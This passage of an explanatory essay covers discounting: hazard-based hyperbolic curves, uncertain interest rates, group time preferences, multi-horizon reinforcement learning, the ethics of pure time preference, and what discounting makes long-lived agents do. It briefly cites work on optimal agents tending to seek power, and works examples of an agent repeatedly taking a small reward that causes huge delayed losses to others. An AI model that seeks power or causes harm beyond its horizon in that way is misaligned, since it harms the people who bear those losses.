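A year later the stranger is still there and the $1 million is due. That is evidence against a high hazard rate, which would probably have ended the offer by now. If you ignored this evidence and reused your original discount curve, you would take the $1 million and abandon your plan.

By Bayes' rule, surviving to time τ multiplies the density of each possible rate by e^(−λτ). The density becomes proportional to e^(−λ(1/k+τ)), which has the same shape as before and a lower mean:

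k′ = k/(1+kτ)

The new curve for a further delay s is 1/(1+k′s). Substituting for k′ gives

1/(1+k′s) = (1+kτ)/(1+k(τ+s)) = D(τ+s)/D(τ)

The right-hand side is the weight of date τ+s relative to date τ in the original plan. The agent therefore still ranks any two later rewards as it did at the start, and it keeps to its plan. For the stranger's offer, k′ is 0.2/74, or about 0.0027, so you value the $1.1 million at about $1.097 million and wait. The discounter in the earlier example gave up 100 for 50 because her curve restarted each day with the same k.

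The result holds for any belief about the hazard rate, because the chance that the stream reaches τ+s, given that it has reached τ, is always D(τ+s)/D(τ). Restarting the curve makes sense for a new promise from another stranger, but not for a promise that has already held for a year.

Dasgupta and Maskin noticed that Sozou's model does not explain the reversals that people report. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they tend to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin write that a person who learns from the hazard should become even more determined to keep the earlier date. The algebra implies only that her preference stays the same, because her February choice already assumed that the task would still exist on 1 April. They point out that "hyperbolic discounting" can mean a failure of stationarity,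 as in Sozou's model, or of time consistency, as in the tax example.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation for reversals is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one bush. The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 10, the blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen on day 20, and the hazard rate is 0.1 a day. Either crop may ripen early, with a 4% chance for each earlier day. In the model, the blackberries are worth about 5.6 on day 0 and the raspberries about 4.7, so the bird chooses the blackberries. If nothing has ripened early by day 10, much of the blackberries' chance of ripening early has passed. They are now worth about 8.2, against 10 for the ripe raspberries, so switching is a sensible response to the news that neither crop ripened early. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned such responses into urges, which mislead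 animals and people when rewards arrive on an unusual schedule.

### Uncertain interest rates

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same averaging to interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He considered projects whose effects last for centuries, such as measures against climate change. Nobody knows what return capital will earn over such periods, so he argued that a planner should average the discount factors under the possible rates rather than the rates themselves.

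Suppose the long-run rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year, compounded continuously.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Constant rate that gives this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.0000008 | 0.068 | 1.3% |

At the average of the two rates, 4%, $1 million in 200 years is worth about $335 today. Using the average weight instead makes it worth about $67,700. After a century the 7% case contributes only about a quarter of one percent of the average weight, so almost all of it comes from the 1% case. Weitzman's proof generalises this. The contribution of a rate r, relative to that of the lowest rate r_min, shrinks like e^(−(r−r_min)t), so the effective rate falls towards r_min.

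Christian Gollier objected that an equally plausible calculation gives the opposite answer. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1% and about $1,097 at 7%, or about $550 on average. A project that costs $1 today and pays $100 in a century has an expected present value of $18.40, so it passes Weitzman's rule. But investing the dollar would yield $550 on average, so a planner who compares future amounts would reject the project. Growing $1 to $550 in a century takes an annual rate of 6.3%, and over longer periods the equivalent rate rises towards 7%, the highest candidate.

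Gollier and Weitzman settled the dispute together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Both calculations treat a dollar as equally useful in every possible future, but people are far richer after a century of 7% returns than after a century of 1% returns, so an extra dollar is less useful to them. If utility is the logarithm of consumption and people save optimally, they consume about 403 times as much in the 7% future, and an extra dollar there counts 1/403 as much. The $1,097 then counts the same as the $2.72. The project's $100 counts for about 50.1 on average, which is 18.4 times 2.72, so the future calculation now agrees with the present one. For other utility functions the planner must also adjust the probabilities, but the two methods still agree and the effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate.

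That answers the objection if the uncertainty is permanent, as Gollier and Weitzman assume. If rates tend to drift back to a known average, the result fails for dates far enough in the future. Weitzman conceded this in 1998, but added that the result could still hold for centuries if the drift is slow. The argument also concerns how to discount money, not wellbeing.

A planner who uses Weitzman's falling rate may later change her mind, but only because she has learned which rate is correct. If she found it to be 7%, she would regret many long projects that had looked worthwhile. A planner who restarted the falling curve every decade would reverse her plans even if she had learned nothing that justified the change.

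### Groups with different discount factors

Averages of exponential curves also arise when several people must decide together. Suppose a group gives equal weight to its two members, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. Its discount function is ½(0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ), which starts 1, 0.7, 0.53. No single γ fits this curve, because the first step of delay removes 30% of a reward's weight, the second removes about 24%, and the loss per step keeps falling towards 10%.

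An agent with an unknown hazard rate keeps to its plan because, as it survives, it shifts its belief towards low rates. In a group, the impatient member still has half the say tomorrow, so the discount curve restarts and the group's plan can change.

Pitis works through a case in which the two members are one person's wishes to work and to play. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a day of play a reward of 0.5 with γ = 0.5, and a day of work a reward of 0.3 with γ = 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

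| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that every way of combining such objectives has this problem if it meets four conditions. The group must satisfy the expected-utility axioms, make consistent plans, be indifferent whenever all its members are, and give every member some influence. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under the first and third conditions, the group's value must be a weighted sum of its members' values. Because the group plans consistently, its value also follows a recursion with its own factor γ_G. Comparing this recursion with the weighted sum gives w₁γ₁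 = w₁γ_G and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_G. The fourth condition means neither weight is zero, so the members' factors must be equal.

Letting the combined reward depend on the past solves this problem. Pitis's scheme needs one extra number for each objective. In the example, that number could record how much weight play still has. Each day, play's weight relative to work is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, so tomorrow's play would be worth 0.5 × 5/9 ≈ 0.28. This is less than the 0.3 from working, so the agent starts work as planned.

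This works well against procrastination but is harsh on a group of people. After ten days the impatient member would have about 0.3% as much say as the patient one, only because the group once made a plan. Restoring the balance each day treats the members equally on every date, but it also brings the reversals back. *Collective intertemporal choice*, by Millner and Heal, describes the conflict as one between time consistency and time invariance, which coincide for a single exponential discounter but have very different implications for a group.

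Economists had already found similar limits for groups that share a stream of consumption. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that if members' time preferences differ at all, every efficient method of combining them is time inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. Adding up the members' utilities produces a present bias, and voting produces cyclical choices. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. The theorems assume time invariance, so they don't apply to a group that changes the weights on its members' utilities over time.

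### A learner made of many discount factors

The arithmetic also offers a way to build a program that discounts hyperbolically. A hyperbolic curve does not fit the recursion that common learning methods use, but it is an average of exponential curves that do:

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ

For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is therefore the same average of its exponential values, and the program can learn each exponential value with the usual recursion. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already simulated this in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009). In their simulation, 200 simple learners with evenly spread discount factors together matched a hyperbola almost perfectly.

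Fedus and colleagues implemented the idea in a neural network. Most of the network is shared, but it has several small output layers, each of which estimates the value of every action under one of a limited number of discount factors. The program chooses actions using a weighted sum of these estimates. It learns the estimates by Q-learning, which estimates how well an agent could do if it acted optimally afterwards. The best later actions may depend on the discount factor, so in a task with many decisions the weighted sum may not be the value of any single policy.

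They first tested it on a task with a single decision. The agent chooses a path, and path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i. At the start of each test, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate from Sozou's density with k = 0.05, which sets the agent's risk of dying on the way. The fourth and fifth paths tie for best, each with an expected reward of 2.22. They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard, then tested it with the hazard and no discounting, so they counted the risk only once.

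The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002. The best agent with a single γ, 0.975, had an error of 0.566 but still chose a correct path. The hyperbolic agent's advantage depended on a good guess about the hazard. An agent that assumed half the true k had an error of 0.814, worse than the best single γ. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

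Next they added the method to Rainbow, a strong program for playing Atari video games. On 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs each, the hyperbolic version beat the original on 14. They then tested a version that learned values for many discount factors but acted on only one. It did about as well as the hyperbolic version, with no significant difference. The gain therefore seems to have come from the extra predictions, which improve what the shared part of the network learns, and not from choosing actions hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues were not entirely surprised, because these games contain little of the uncertain hazard that would make a hyperbolic curve useful.

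The program also uses the same weights throughout a game, so its discount curve starts over at every step. An agent that treated its own survival as evidence of a lower risk would shift the weights towards higher discount factors as the game went on. Both agents would act the same in the path task, because it involves only one decision.

Later experiments, summarised in Ali's *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), tried the method on games that generate new levels, so the agent faces situations it never met in training. In these games, learning over many horizons was not enough by itself, and the discount curve the agent used to choose its actions did affect its performance. A hyperbolic version of another family of learning methods beat its standard counterparts. Ali also notes that if an agent could estimate the true hazard rate, it could go back to a single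 γ chosen to match that rate.

*UGAE* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2023) extends a widely used training method to any discount curve, including a family that ranges continuously from exponential to hyperbolic. The program must still estimate the value of rewards that come after the steps it has observed. Only an exponential curve avoids extra error in this estimate, because only an exponential satisfies D(s+t) = D(s)D(t). In the paper's experiments, the method did better than estimating values from complete runs, and it matched or surpassed exponential discounting.

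## Is it rational to prefer a reward merely because it comes sooner?

Risk is a reason to want a reward sooner, but not if the reward is certain to arrive. Suppose a woman can have an enjoyable hour this year or an equally enjoyable hour in ten years. Both are certain, and neither affects anything else in her life. If she still prefers the earlier hour, she has a pure time preference.

### Four reasons for wanting something earlier

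Someone who would rather have $100 today than in ten years may have any of these reasons:

- The later payment may never arrive, or she may not be there to receive it.
- She could invest the $100 now and have more in ten years.
- She expects to be richer in ten years, so $100 will do less for her then.
- Today is nearer.

Of these reasons to prefer an earlier reward, only nearness itself involves pure time preference. It is also the only one that still applies when an agent's rewards measure utility and its transition probabilities already include the risk.

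Economists separate nearness from growing wealth with the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who analysed saving in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, ρ is the pure rate of time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast extra consumption becomes less useful as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is half as useful to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it is a quarter as useful. After t years of growth, consumption is e^(gt) times as large, so an extra dollar is e^(−ηgt) times as useful. Pure time preference multiplies its weight by another e^(−ρt), so r = ρ + ηg.

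The rule became famous in a dispute over climate change between the economists Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the subject for the British government, and William Nordhaus. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, lists the values they used, which give these weights for a benefit 100 years away:

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rate ρ | 0.1% | 1% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth g | 1.3% | 2% |
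| Discount rate r | 1.4% | 5% |
| Weight from the pure rate alone | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| Weight from growth alone | 0.273 | 0.018 |
| Combined weight | 0.247 | 0.0067 |

Preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $247,000 today with Stern's values, about 37 times the $6,700 it is worth with Nordhaus's. The pure rates account for a factor of 2.5 and the growth terms for a factor of 15, so most of the gap would remain if they agreed about pure time preference. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) explain in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that Stern's 0.1% allows for the chance that humanity dies out, so it is not a pure preference for earlier rewards.

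The Ramsey rule doesn't include the return on investments. Suppose the Ramsey rate is 3%, a proposed project returns 4%, and other unfunded projects return 6%. The proposed project is better than consuming the money now, but the other projects are better still. The chance to invest elsewhere is therefore a reason to choose the better investment, but it doesn't justify caring less about the people who will benefit.

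### The case against a pure preference

The argument is that a person needs a reason to rationally prefer one of two equally large rewards, and a difference in date is not a reason by itself. So nobody can rationally prefer a reward merely because it comes sooner.

Henry Sidgwick defended the second premise in *The Methods of Ethics*, holding that no moment of a person's life matters more than another because of its date. John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He allowed that a near advantage may deserve more weight because it is more certain, or because a person's capacity to enjoy it will change. But he thought that rationality requires equal concern for all parts of one's life, and that position in time alone is no reason to favour one of them.

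Other writers explained the preference as an error. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective", meaning that we see future pleasures as smaller than they will be. Ramsey blamed "weakness of the imagination". This explanation applies to a woman who would change her mind if she pictured the later hour as vividly as the earlier one. If she already pictures both equally well and still wants the earlier one, she isn't underestimating the later one, and the objection to her preference must rest on the two premises.

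Small pure discount rates have large effects over long periods. At 1% a year, a harm 500 years away has a weight of e⁻⁵, about 1/148. A planner with this rate would rather let a disaster kill 147 people in 2526 than let one person die today, even if the disaster were certain and the later lives just as good. Parfit, in *An attack on the social discount rate*, wrote that a "mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". He accepted that remoteness in time roughly correlates with facts that do matter, but he wanted to abandon the discount rate because the correlation is so rough.

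Extending the same curve into the past makes a death in 1526 about 148 times as bad as a death today, the kind of implication Greaves calls absurd. A discounter can avoid it by discounting only the future and giving the past full weight, but she can then foresee regretting her own choices. In Greaves's example, Ben gives each future day's doughnuts 40% of the weight he gives the previous day's. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because 2 × 0.4 is less than 1. He still agrees on Tuesday, but by Wednesday both days count fully and he wishes he had chosen the two. Ben discounts exponentially and never tries to change his plan, yet he knows he will regret it. Greaves thinks this is arguably less serious than making a plan and expecting to abandon it.

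If dates don't matter, it is also irrational to prefer a longer pain in the past to a shorter one in the future. Parfit imagined waking up in hospital, unsure whether you had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan accept the conclusion that this hope is irrational in *Against Time Bias* (2015), and Sullivan defends neutrality between all times in her book *Time Biases* (2018). People who find the hope reasonable must either reject the premise that dates don't matter or explain why the difference between past and future matters when the difference between the near and distant future does not.

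*Once Upon a Time Preference* (Traeger, 2012) argues against pure time preference from axioms about risk, without any ethical premise. Suppose an agent dislikes risk to its total reward X and maximizes the average of −e^(−0.1X). It prefers a sure reward of 4 to a coin flip between 10 and 0, because the coin flip is worth about 3.8 to it. If both options are delayed until discounting halves their weight, the sure reward counts as 2, while the coin flip, now between 5 and 0, is worth about 2.2, so the agent prefers the coin flip. Its preference changes because discounting shrinks the stakes, and the agent minds risk less when the stakes are smaller.

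Traeger requires that an agent's ranking of risky options stay the same when all of them are delayed equally. An agent can meet this requirement and still discount if it evaluates risk afresh at each step, but it will then give up some reward for early news that it cannot use. Traeger rules that out as irrational, which leaves a pure rate of time preference of zero. This argument applies only to agents with a separate aversion to risk in the total reward. The standard model assumes no such aversion. Even agents that have it may give less weight to the future as it becomes more uncertain.

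### Does a preference need a reason?

David Hume rejected the first premise, writing in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what we admit is our own lesser good. On this view, preferring earlier pleasures is a matter of taste, like preferring sweet food, and someone who does so knowing all the facts is not making a mistake.

Parfit replied by imagining a man who cares about pleasure and pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to whatever he will feel on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much. Most people find this irrational, which suggests that some preferences need reasons. A follower of Hume can insist that the man is merely odd. She can also say that nearness is less arbitrary than falling on a Tuesday, but then she is offering a reason for preferring sooner rewards.

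Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson take a middle position in *Pure Time Preference* (2011). They argue that even if a reward's date is no reason to prefer it, the date may be a neutral ground for the preference, so that rationality permits the preference without supporting it. This is probably the most that the Humean view can establish. The view equally permits a γ of 1 or above, and gives a patient person no reason to become less patient. Fonseca also objects in *The Koopmans Axiomatization* that calling impatience a taste does not explain why nearly everyone is impatient to some degree, when tastes in things like toothpaste vary widely.

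### Weaker ties to later selves

Another defence is that the two rewards differ in more than their dates. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is the set of psychological connections between her present and later selves, such as memories, intentions and character traits. These connections come in degrees and usually weaken over time. If her concern for her later selves can reasonably weaken with them, she can rationally care less about a reward in forty years than about one next year.

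Parfit did not think his conclusion justified a discount for time itself. If a person's psychological connections to her future self stay equally strong for ten years, her concern for that self should too. Nor did he think it excused serious imprudence. A boy who starts smoking may care little about the man he will become, but by making that man ill he is harming him much as he might harm a stranger. Parfit thought we should criticise such a choice as immoral, even if we could no longer call it irrational.

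Psychological connections also don't weaken by a constant fraction each year. A religious conversion or a brain injury can break many of them in a week, while twenty settled years of middle age may break few. Arif Ahmed adds in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that someone who cares about both fading connections and unbroken continuity will discount in a way that others can exploit. If half of her concern is permanent and half fades by 10% a year, her discount curve is the average of two exponential curves, and it restarts each year. Like the group whose members have different discount factors, she makes plans that she will later reverse.

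### How much saving is too much?

The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed that treating all generations alike was a reasonable moral requirement, but thought it was too demanding. His *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) starts with an argument he credits to Koopmans. Suppose only the first generation can invest, and every unit it gives up produces 0.001 units a year forever. Without discounting, the first generation's loss is finite while the gain to later generations has no limit, so however much the first generation has given up, it should give up more.

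That investment is artificial, so Arrow also considered an economy in which every generation can invest at the same return, α. The best plan makes the return equal to the Ramsey rate, so consumption grows at the rate g = (α − ρ)/η. Capital must grow at that rate as well, and the share of income that people save is therefore

s = g/α = (α − ρ)/(ηα)

If ρ is zero, the share of income saved is 1/η, whatever the return. Arrow cites estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which would require saving at least two thirds of all income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and tentatively proposed a pure rate of about 1%. Greaves notes that the sacrifice is especially hard to defend because the people who benefit will be richer than those who make it.

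Arrow's remedy is weak, however. With a return of 5% and η = 1.5, a pure rate of 1% only lowers saving from 67% of income to 53%. Lowering it to 20% requires a pure rate of 3.5%, at which wellbeing a century from now counts for 3% as much as wellbeing today. Raising η to 4 lowers saving to 25% with no pure discounting at all. Greaves reports that some economists, including Partha Dasgupta, favour a higher η for this reason, and that others point to technical progress, which also reduces the best level of saving.

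Philosophers have objected that the argument confuses how good an outcome is with how much people are obliged to sacrifice for it. A parent who spends money on her own child can still think that a stranger's child matters just as much. Arrow himself ended up close to this position, suggesting that each generation gives full weight to its own utility and an equal, smaller weight to every later generation's. These weights, 1, β, β, β and so on, are the quasi-hyperbolic weights with γ = 1. Since no generation controls what the next one saves, the result is a game between generations. Arrow observed that the economy may then follow the path an exponential discounter would choose, even though no generation discounts exponentially.

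The worry about saving hardly applies within an ordinary lifetime. Someone who has forty years to live, earns no interest and doesn't discount will spread her savings evenly over those years. Not discounting demands extreme saving only when there are always more years to save for.

### Can a ranking treat every date alike?

Endless streams also cause a logical problem for anyone who rejects pure time preference. In 1965 Peter Diamond published a result that Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, call the Diamond–Yaari impossibility result. No ranking of endless streams can satisfy all of these conditions:

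- Equal treatment: rearranging the rewards of finitely many dates makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- Sensitivity: a stream with more at some date, and no less at any other, is better.
- Continuity: if a series of streams, none worse than A, gets closer and closer to B at all dates at once, then B is not worse than A.

An example shows the conflict. Let stream A consist of a 1 followed by longer and longer blocks:

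1; 0, 1/2; 0, 1/3, 2/3; 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4; …

Suppose we rearrange the rewards on the first day and in the block of quarters. The first day gets the 0 from the block, the block's other rewards each move one day earlier, and the first day's 1 goes at the end of the block. The block becomes 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1. The first day's reward has fallen by 1, and the rewards on four other days have each risen by 1/4. By equal treatment, the new stream is exactly as good as A.

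With the block of hundredths, the same rearrangement takes 1 from the first day and gives a hundred later days 1/100 each. Larger blocks make each gain as small as we like, so the rearranged streams approach a stream B that matches A except for a 0 on the first day. By continuity, B is not worse than A. But B has a smaller reward on the first day and the same rewards on every other day, so by sensitivity it is worse.

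Even without continuity, no way of assigning numerical values to streams can satisfy both equal treatment and sensitivity. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved this in 2003, and it holds even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. Their proof constructs two streams for every real number between 0 and 1, with one stream slightly better than the other. Both streams for a larger number are better than both for a smaller one. The values of each pair would therefore mark the ends of an interval on the number line, and no two intervals would overlap. Each interval would contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

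A ranking without numerical values can still exist. Greaves cites a 1980 proof by Lars-Gunnar Svensson that a complete ranking can satisfy equal treatment if we drop the usual continuity condition. But William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so people can't use it to make decisions.

The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, is explicit but incomplete. It ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually stays ahead, much like the rule that Bowling and colleagues use for tasks that never end. It ranks A above B because A is always ahead by 1, so it violates continuity. Some versions still favour early rewards. For example, the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … differ only in the order of each pair of days. The first stream's running total is ahead half the time and never behind,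 so a version that requires only a running total at least as high ranks it first. This does not violate equal treatment, because turning one stream into the other takes infinitely many swaps.

Asheim and colleagues keep numerical values but weaken sensitivity. They object that in a well-known model with an exhaustible resource, any constant positive discount rate undermines the wellbeing of distant generations, even when constant wellbeing could be sustained forever. Their main condition applies when the present generation is better off than all later ones, which share the same level of wellbeing. If the present generation makes a sacrifice that raises all later generations equally, and is still better off than they are, the result cannot count as worse.

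Some rules count the present reward only when it is lower than the value of the future. For example, let u be the present reward and w the value of the future. The whole stream could be worth 0.1u + 0.9w if u is below w, and w otherwise. A stream of 5s with a single 2 is then worth 4.7, whether the 2 comes first or fifty steps later. On the same scale, exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 gives 4.7 in the first case and about 4.998 in the second. The drawback of the first rule is that raising today's reward from 5 to 50 adds nothing if every later reward is 5.

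Requiring continuity does not justify a pure rate of 1%. Greaves quotes Dasgupta's reply that any positive rate, however small, is enough. A rate of 0.0001% a year satisfies the theorems and takes only 0.05% off the weight of a harm 500 years away. Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid pure discounting by allowing for extinction. If the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be, the expected undiscounted total is finite too.

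### Other people's rewards

A woman who takes 50 now instead of 100 later bears the loss herself, but when a government makes the same choice, the loss may fall on other people, who may not have been born yet. Hume's defence is much weaker in that case, because a person's taste for having her own pleasures early is no reason to give other people's pleasures less weight. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that at a pure rate of 2%, a life that begins in 35 years counts for half as much as an identical life that begins now, which they call discrimination by date of birth. They also suggest that Koopmans meant his results to apply to a single consumer, not a society.

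Some economists reply that a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences, including their impatience. But the people who will live in 2126 cannot vote today. Chichilnisky and colleagues add that people's impatience in their own affairs does not morally justify treating others differently because they were born decades apart.

Greaves describes another objection, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century with a lifetime wellbeing of 70, or a hundred years later with 80. Living later would be better for her and would affect nobody else. But at a pure discount rate of 1% a year, the later life counts as about 29, so a discounting planner would choose the worse life for her. A defender of discounting must therefore reject the principle that a change is an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

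The best argument for discounting other people's wellbeing may be that people have special reasons to care about those close to them. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers broadly agree on a pure rate of zero partly because they have neglected such reasons. Parfit had objected that special ties might allow parents to help their own children first, but don't make it less serious to inflict grave harm on strangers. He had also argued that a discount based on such ties should level off once everyone affected is a stranger, while an exponential discount keeps growing. Arrow cites a survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues that fits this leveling off, since people gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away.

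Pure discounting also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) observes that generations overlap, so a planner who discounts future wellbeing gives less weight to the lifetimes of younger people than to those of older people. At a pure rate of 3%, the life of a child born when a parent is 25 counts for slightly less than half as much as the parent's.

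## What does discounting make a long-lived agent do?

Whatever the reason for discounting, it limits how long an agent will wait for something better. Suppose the agent can take a reward r now or a larger reward R after n steps. The larger reward is worth γⁿR today, so the agent waits only if

γⁿ > r/R

With γ = 0.99, the agent will wait up to 68 steps for a reward twice as large as an immediate one, 229 steps for one ten times as large, and 458 steps for one a hundred times as large. Each further tenfold increase in the reward adds only 229 steps to the longest wait it will accept. With γ = 0.9, each tenfold increase adds about 22.

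### A sudden change of path

Suppose a walker must choose between a short path that leads to a reward of 10 after two steps and a long path that leads to a reward of 15 after eight. The long path takes six more steps, so it has the higher discounted reward only if γ⁶ is greater than 10/15, which means γ must be above about 0.9347.

| γ | Short path | Long path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.10 | 6.46 | Short |
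| 0.93 | 8.65 | 8.39 | Short |
| 0.94 | 8.84 | 9.14 | Long |
| 0.99 | 9.80 | 13.84 | Long |

The value of each path changes smoothly with γ, but the best choice switches abruptly. Raising the discount factor from 0.934 to 0.935 barely changes the value of either path, yet it changes which one the walker takes. Walkers with factors of 0.94 and 0.99 take the same path, although their effective horizons are about 17 steps and 100 steps respectively.

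With more complicated rewards, the ranking of two routes can reverse several times as γ rises. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, prove that in a problem with N states and no randomness, the ranking of any two routes from the same state can reverse at most 2N − 2 times. They also show that γ can make a difference exactly when the agent may have to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. For example, an agent that can move from any state to any other in a single step should go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there, whatever its γ.

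### Harm beyond the horizon

The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can press a button that brings a reward of 0.01 now and a loss of 1,000,000 in 2,000 steps. The loss is multiplied by 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, so it counts for only about 0.002 today, and the agent presses the button. It would refuse only if the loss were more than about 5.4 million, or came within about 1,830 steps.

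If the agent can press the button at every step, it always does, because each press is worth about 0.008 when it happens. It collects 0.01 a step for the first 2,000 steps, then loses 1,000,000 at every step. It keeps pressing even then, because earlier presses have already determined the losses of the next 2,000 steps and one more press is still worth as much as the first. Its long-run average reward is about −1,000,000 a step. The consistency of exponential discounting doesn't prevent this, because the agent is following its original plan throughout.

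A γ of 0.999 would prevent this, because the loss would then count for about 135,000. But the same problem occurs at longer delays, since even with this γ, a loss of 1,000,000 in 20,000 steps again counts for about 0.002. An agent that acts ten times a second takes 20,000 steps in about 33 minutes.

Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on what γ stands for. If there is a 1% chance at each step that everything ends, the loss has about two chances in a billion of ever happening, and ignoring it is sensible. But this reasoning holds only if whoever would bear the loss faces that same risk of ending. A workshop may have a 1% chance of closing each day, but if its owner poisons a river, the people downstream will suffer whether or not the workshop is still open.

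### Putting off costs

Discounting makes an agent prefer good things sooner and bad things later. An agent with γ = 0.99 per day counts a penalty of 100 as 100 if it incurs it today, 99 if tomorrow and about 37 if in a hundred days. If the penalty stays the same and waiting does no harm, the agent gains by postponing it every day, so it never incurs it.

Usually waiting does do some damage. Suppose a leaking roof costs c to mend and causes d worth of damage each day until someone mends it. Mending it today costs c, and mending it tomorrow costs d + γc, so the agent puts the job off if

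d < (1−γ)c

The condition is the same every day, so an agent that puts off the repair once puts it off forever. If the repair costs 100, an agent with γ = 0.99 leaves the leak unrepaired when the damage is less than 1 a day. With γ = 0.9, it tolerates up to 10 a day, so over a year it may accept 3,650 in damage to avoid a bill of 100.

An agent with discount factor γ does better by postponing a penalty that grows by a factor h each step, as long as γh is below 1. At γ = 0.99, it keeps postponing any penalty that grows by less than about 1.01% a step, however large the penalty eventually becomes.

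Many people would rather have a painful injection today than next week, which a discounted sum of pains alone cannot explain. They may dread the injection while they wait. Dread is itself unpleasant, so a model can include it as a negative reward on each day of waiting, like the damage from the roof.

### Investing and running down a stock

An agent may instead be able to leave rewards to grow. If one unit becomes g units a step later, leaving it is worth γg today, compared with 1 for taking it, so the agent should leave it as long as γg is greater than 1. For a stock that grows by 3% a step, this means a γ above 1/1.03, or about 0.971.

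Suppose the stock is 1,000 units of timber. The owner could cut about 29.1 units at the start of every step, and the remaining trees would grow back to 1,000 by the next. With γ = 0.96, doing this forever is worth 29.1/0.04, or about 728. Cutting everything at once is worth 1,000, so she clears the forest. With γ = 0.98, cutting 29.1 units per step forever is worth about 1,456. But she can do better by cutting nothing today, because each step of waiting multiplies the discounted value of the whole forest by 0.98 × 1.03, or about 1.009. Waiting another step is always better, so, as with the prize that doubled at every wait, there is no best time to stop waiting.

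These extremes come from assuming that the thousandth unit of timber is as useful as the first. If rewards rise with the logarithm of consumption instead, the best policy is to consume a fraction 1−γ of the stock at each step, whatever the growth factor g. The stock then changes by a factor of γg per step. With 3% growth, an agent with γ = 0.99 uses 1% of its stock each step and has about seven times as much after a hundred steps. An agent with γ = 0.95 uses 5% each step and ends up with about 11% of its original stock. The threshold is still 0.971, but now the stock grows if γ is above it and shrinks if γ is below it.

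### Fishing a species to extinction

Living stocks also stop growing when they become crowded. Suppose a lake has room for 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of x tonnes grows by 0.03x(1 − x/1000) tonnes a year. A small stock grows by almost 3% a year, and a full lake does not grow at all. Leaving one more tonne in the water costs the owner a tonne today. Next year she gets that tonne back, plus whatever extra growth it caused. She should therefore let the stock settle where the growth from one more tonne equals her discount rate, (1−γ)/γ. If she pays nothing to catch the fish and sells them at a constant price, her best plan is:

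| γ per year | Discount rate | Stock she keeps (tonnes) | Catch per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 483 | 7.49 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 332 | 6.65 |
| 0.98 | 2.04% | 160 | 4.03 |
| 0.97 | 3.09% | 0 | 0 |

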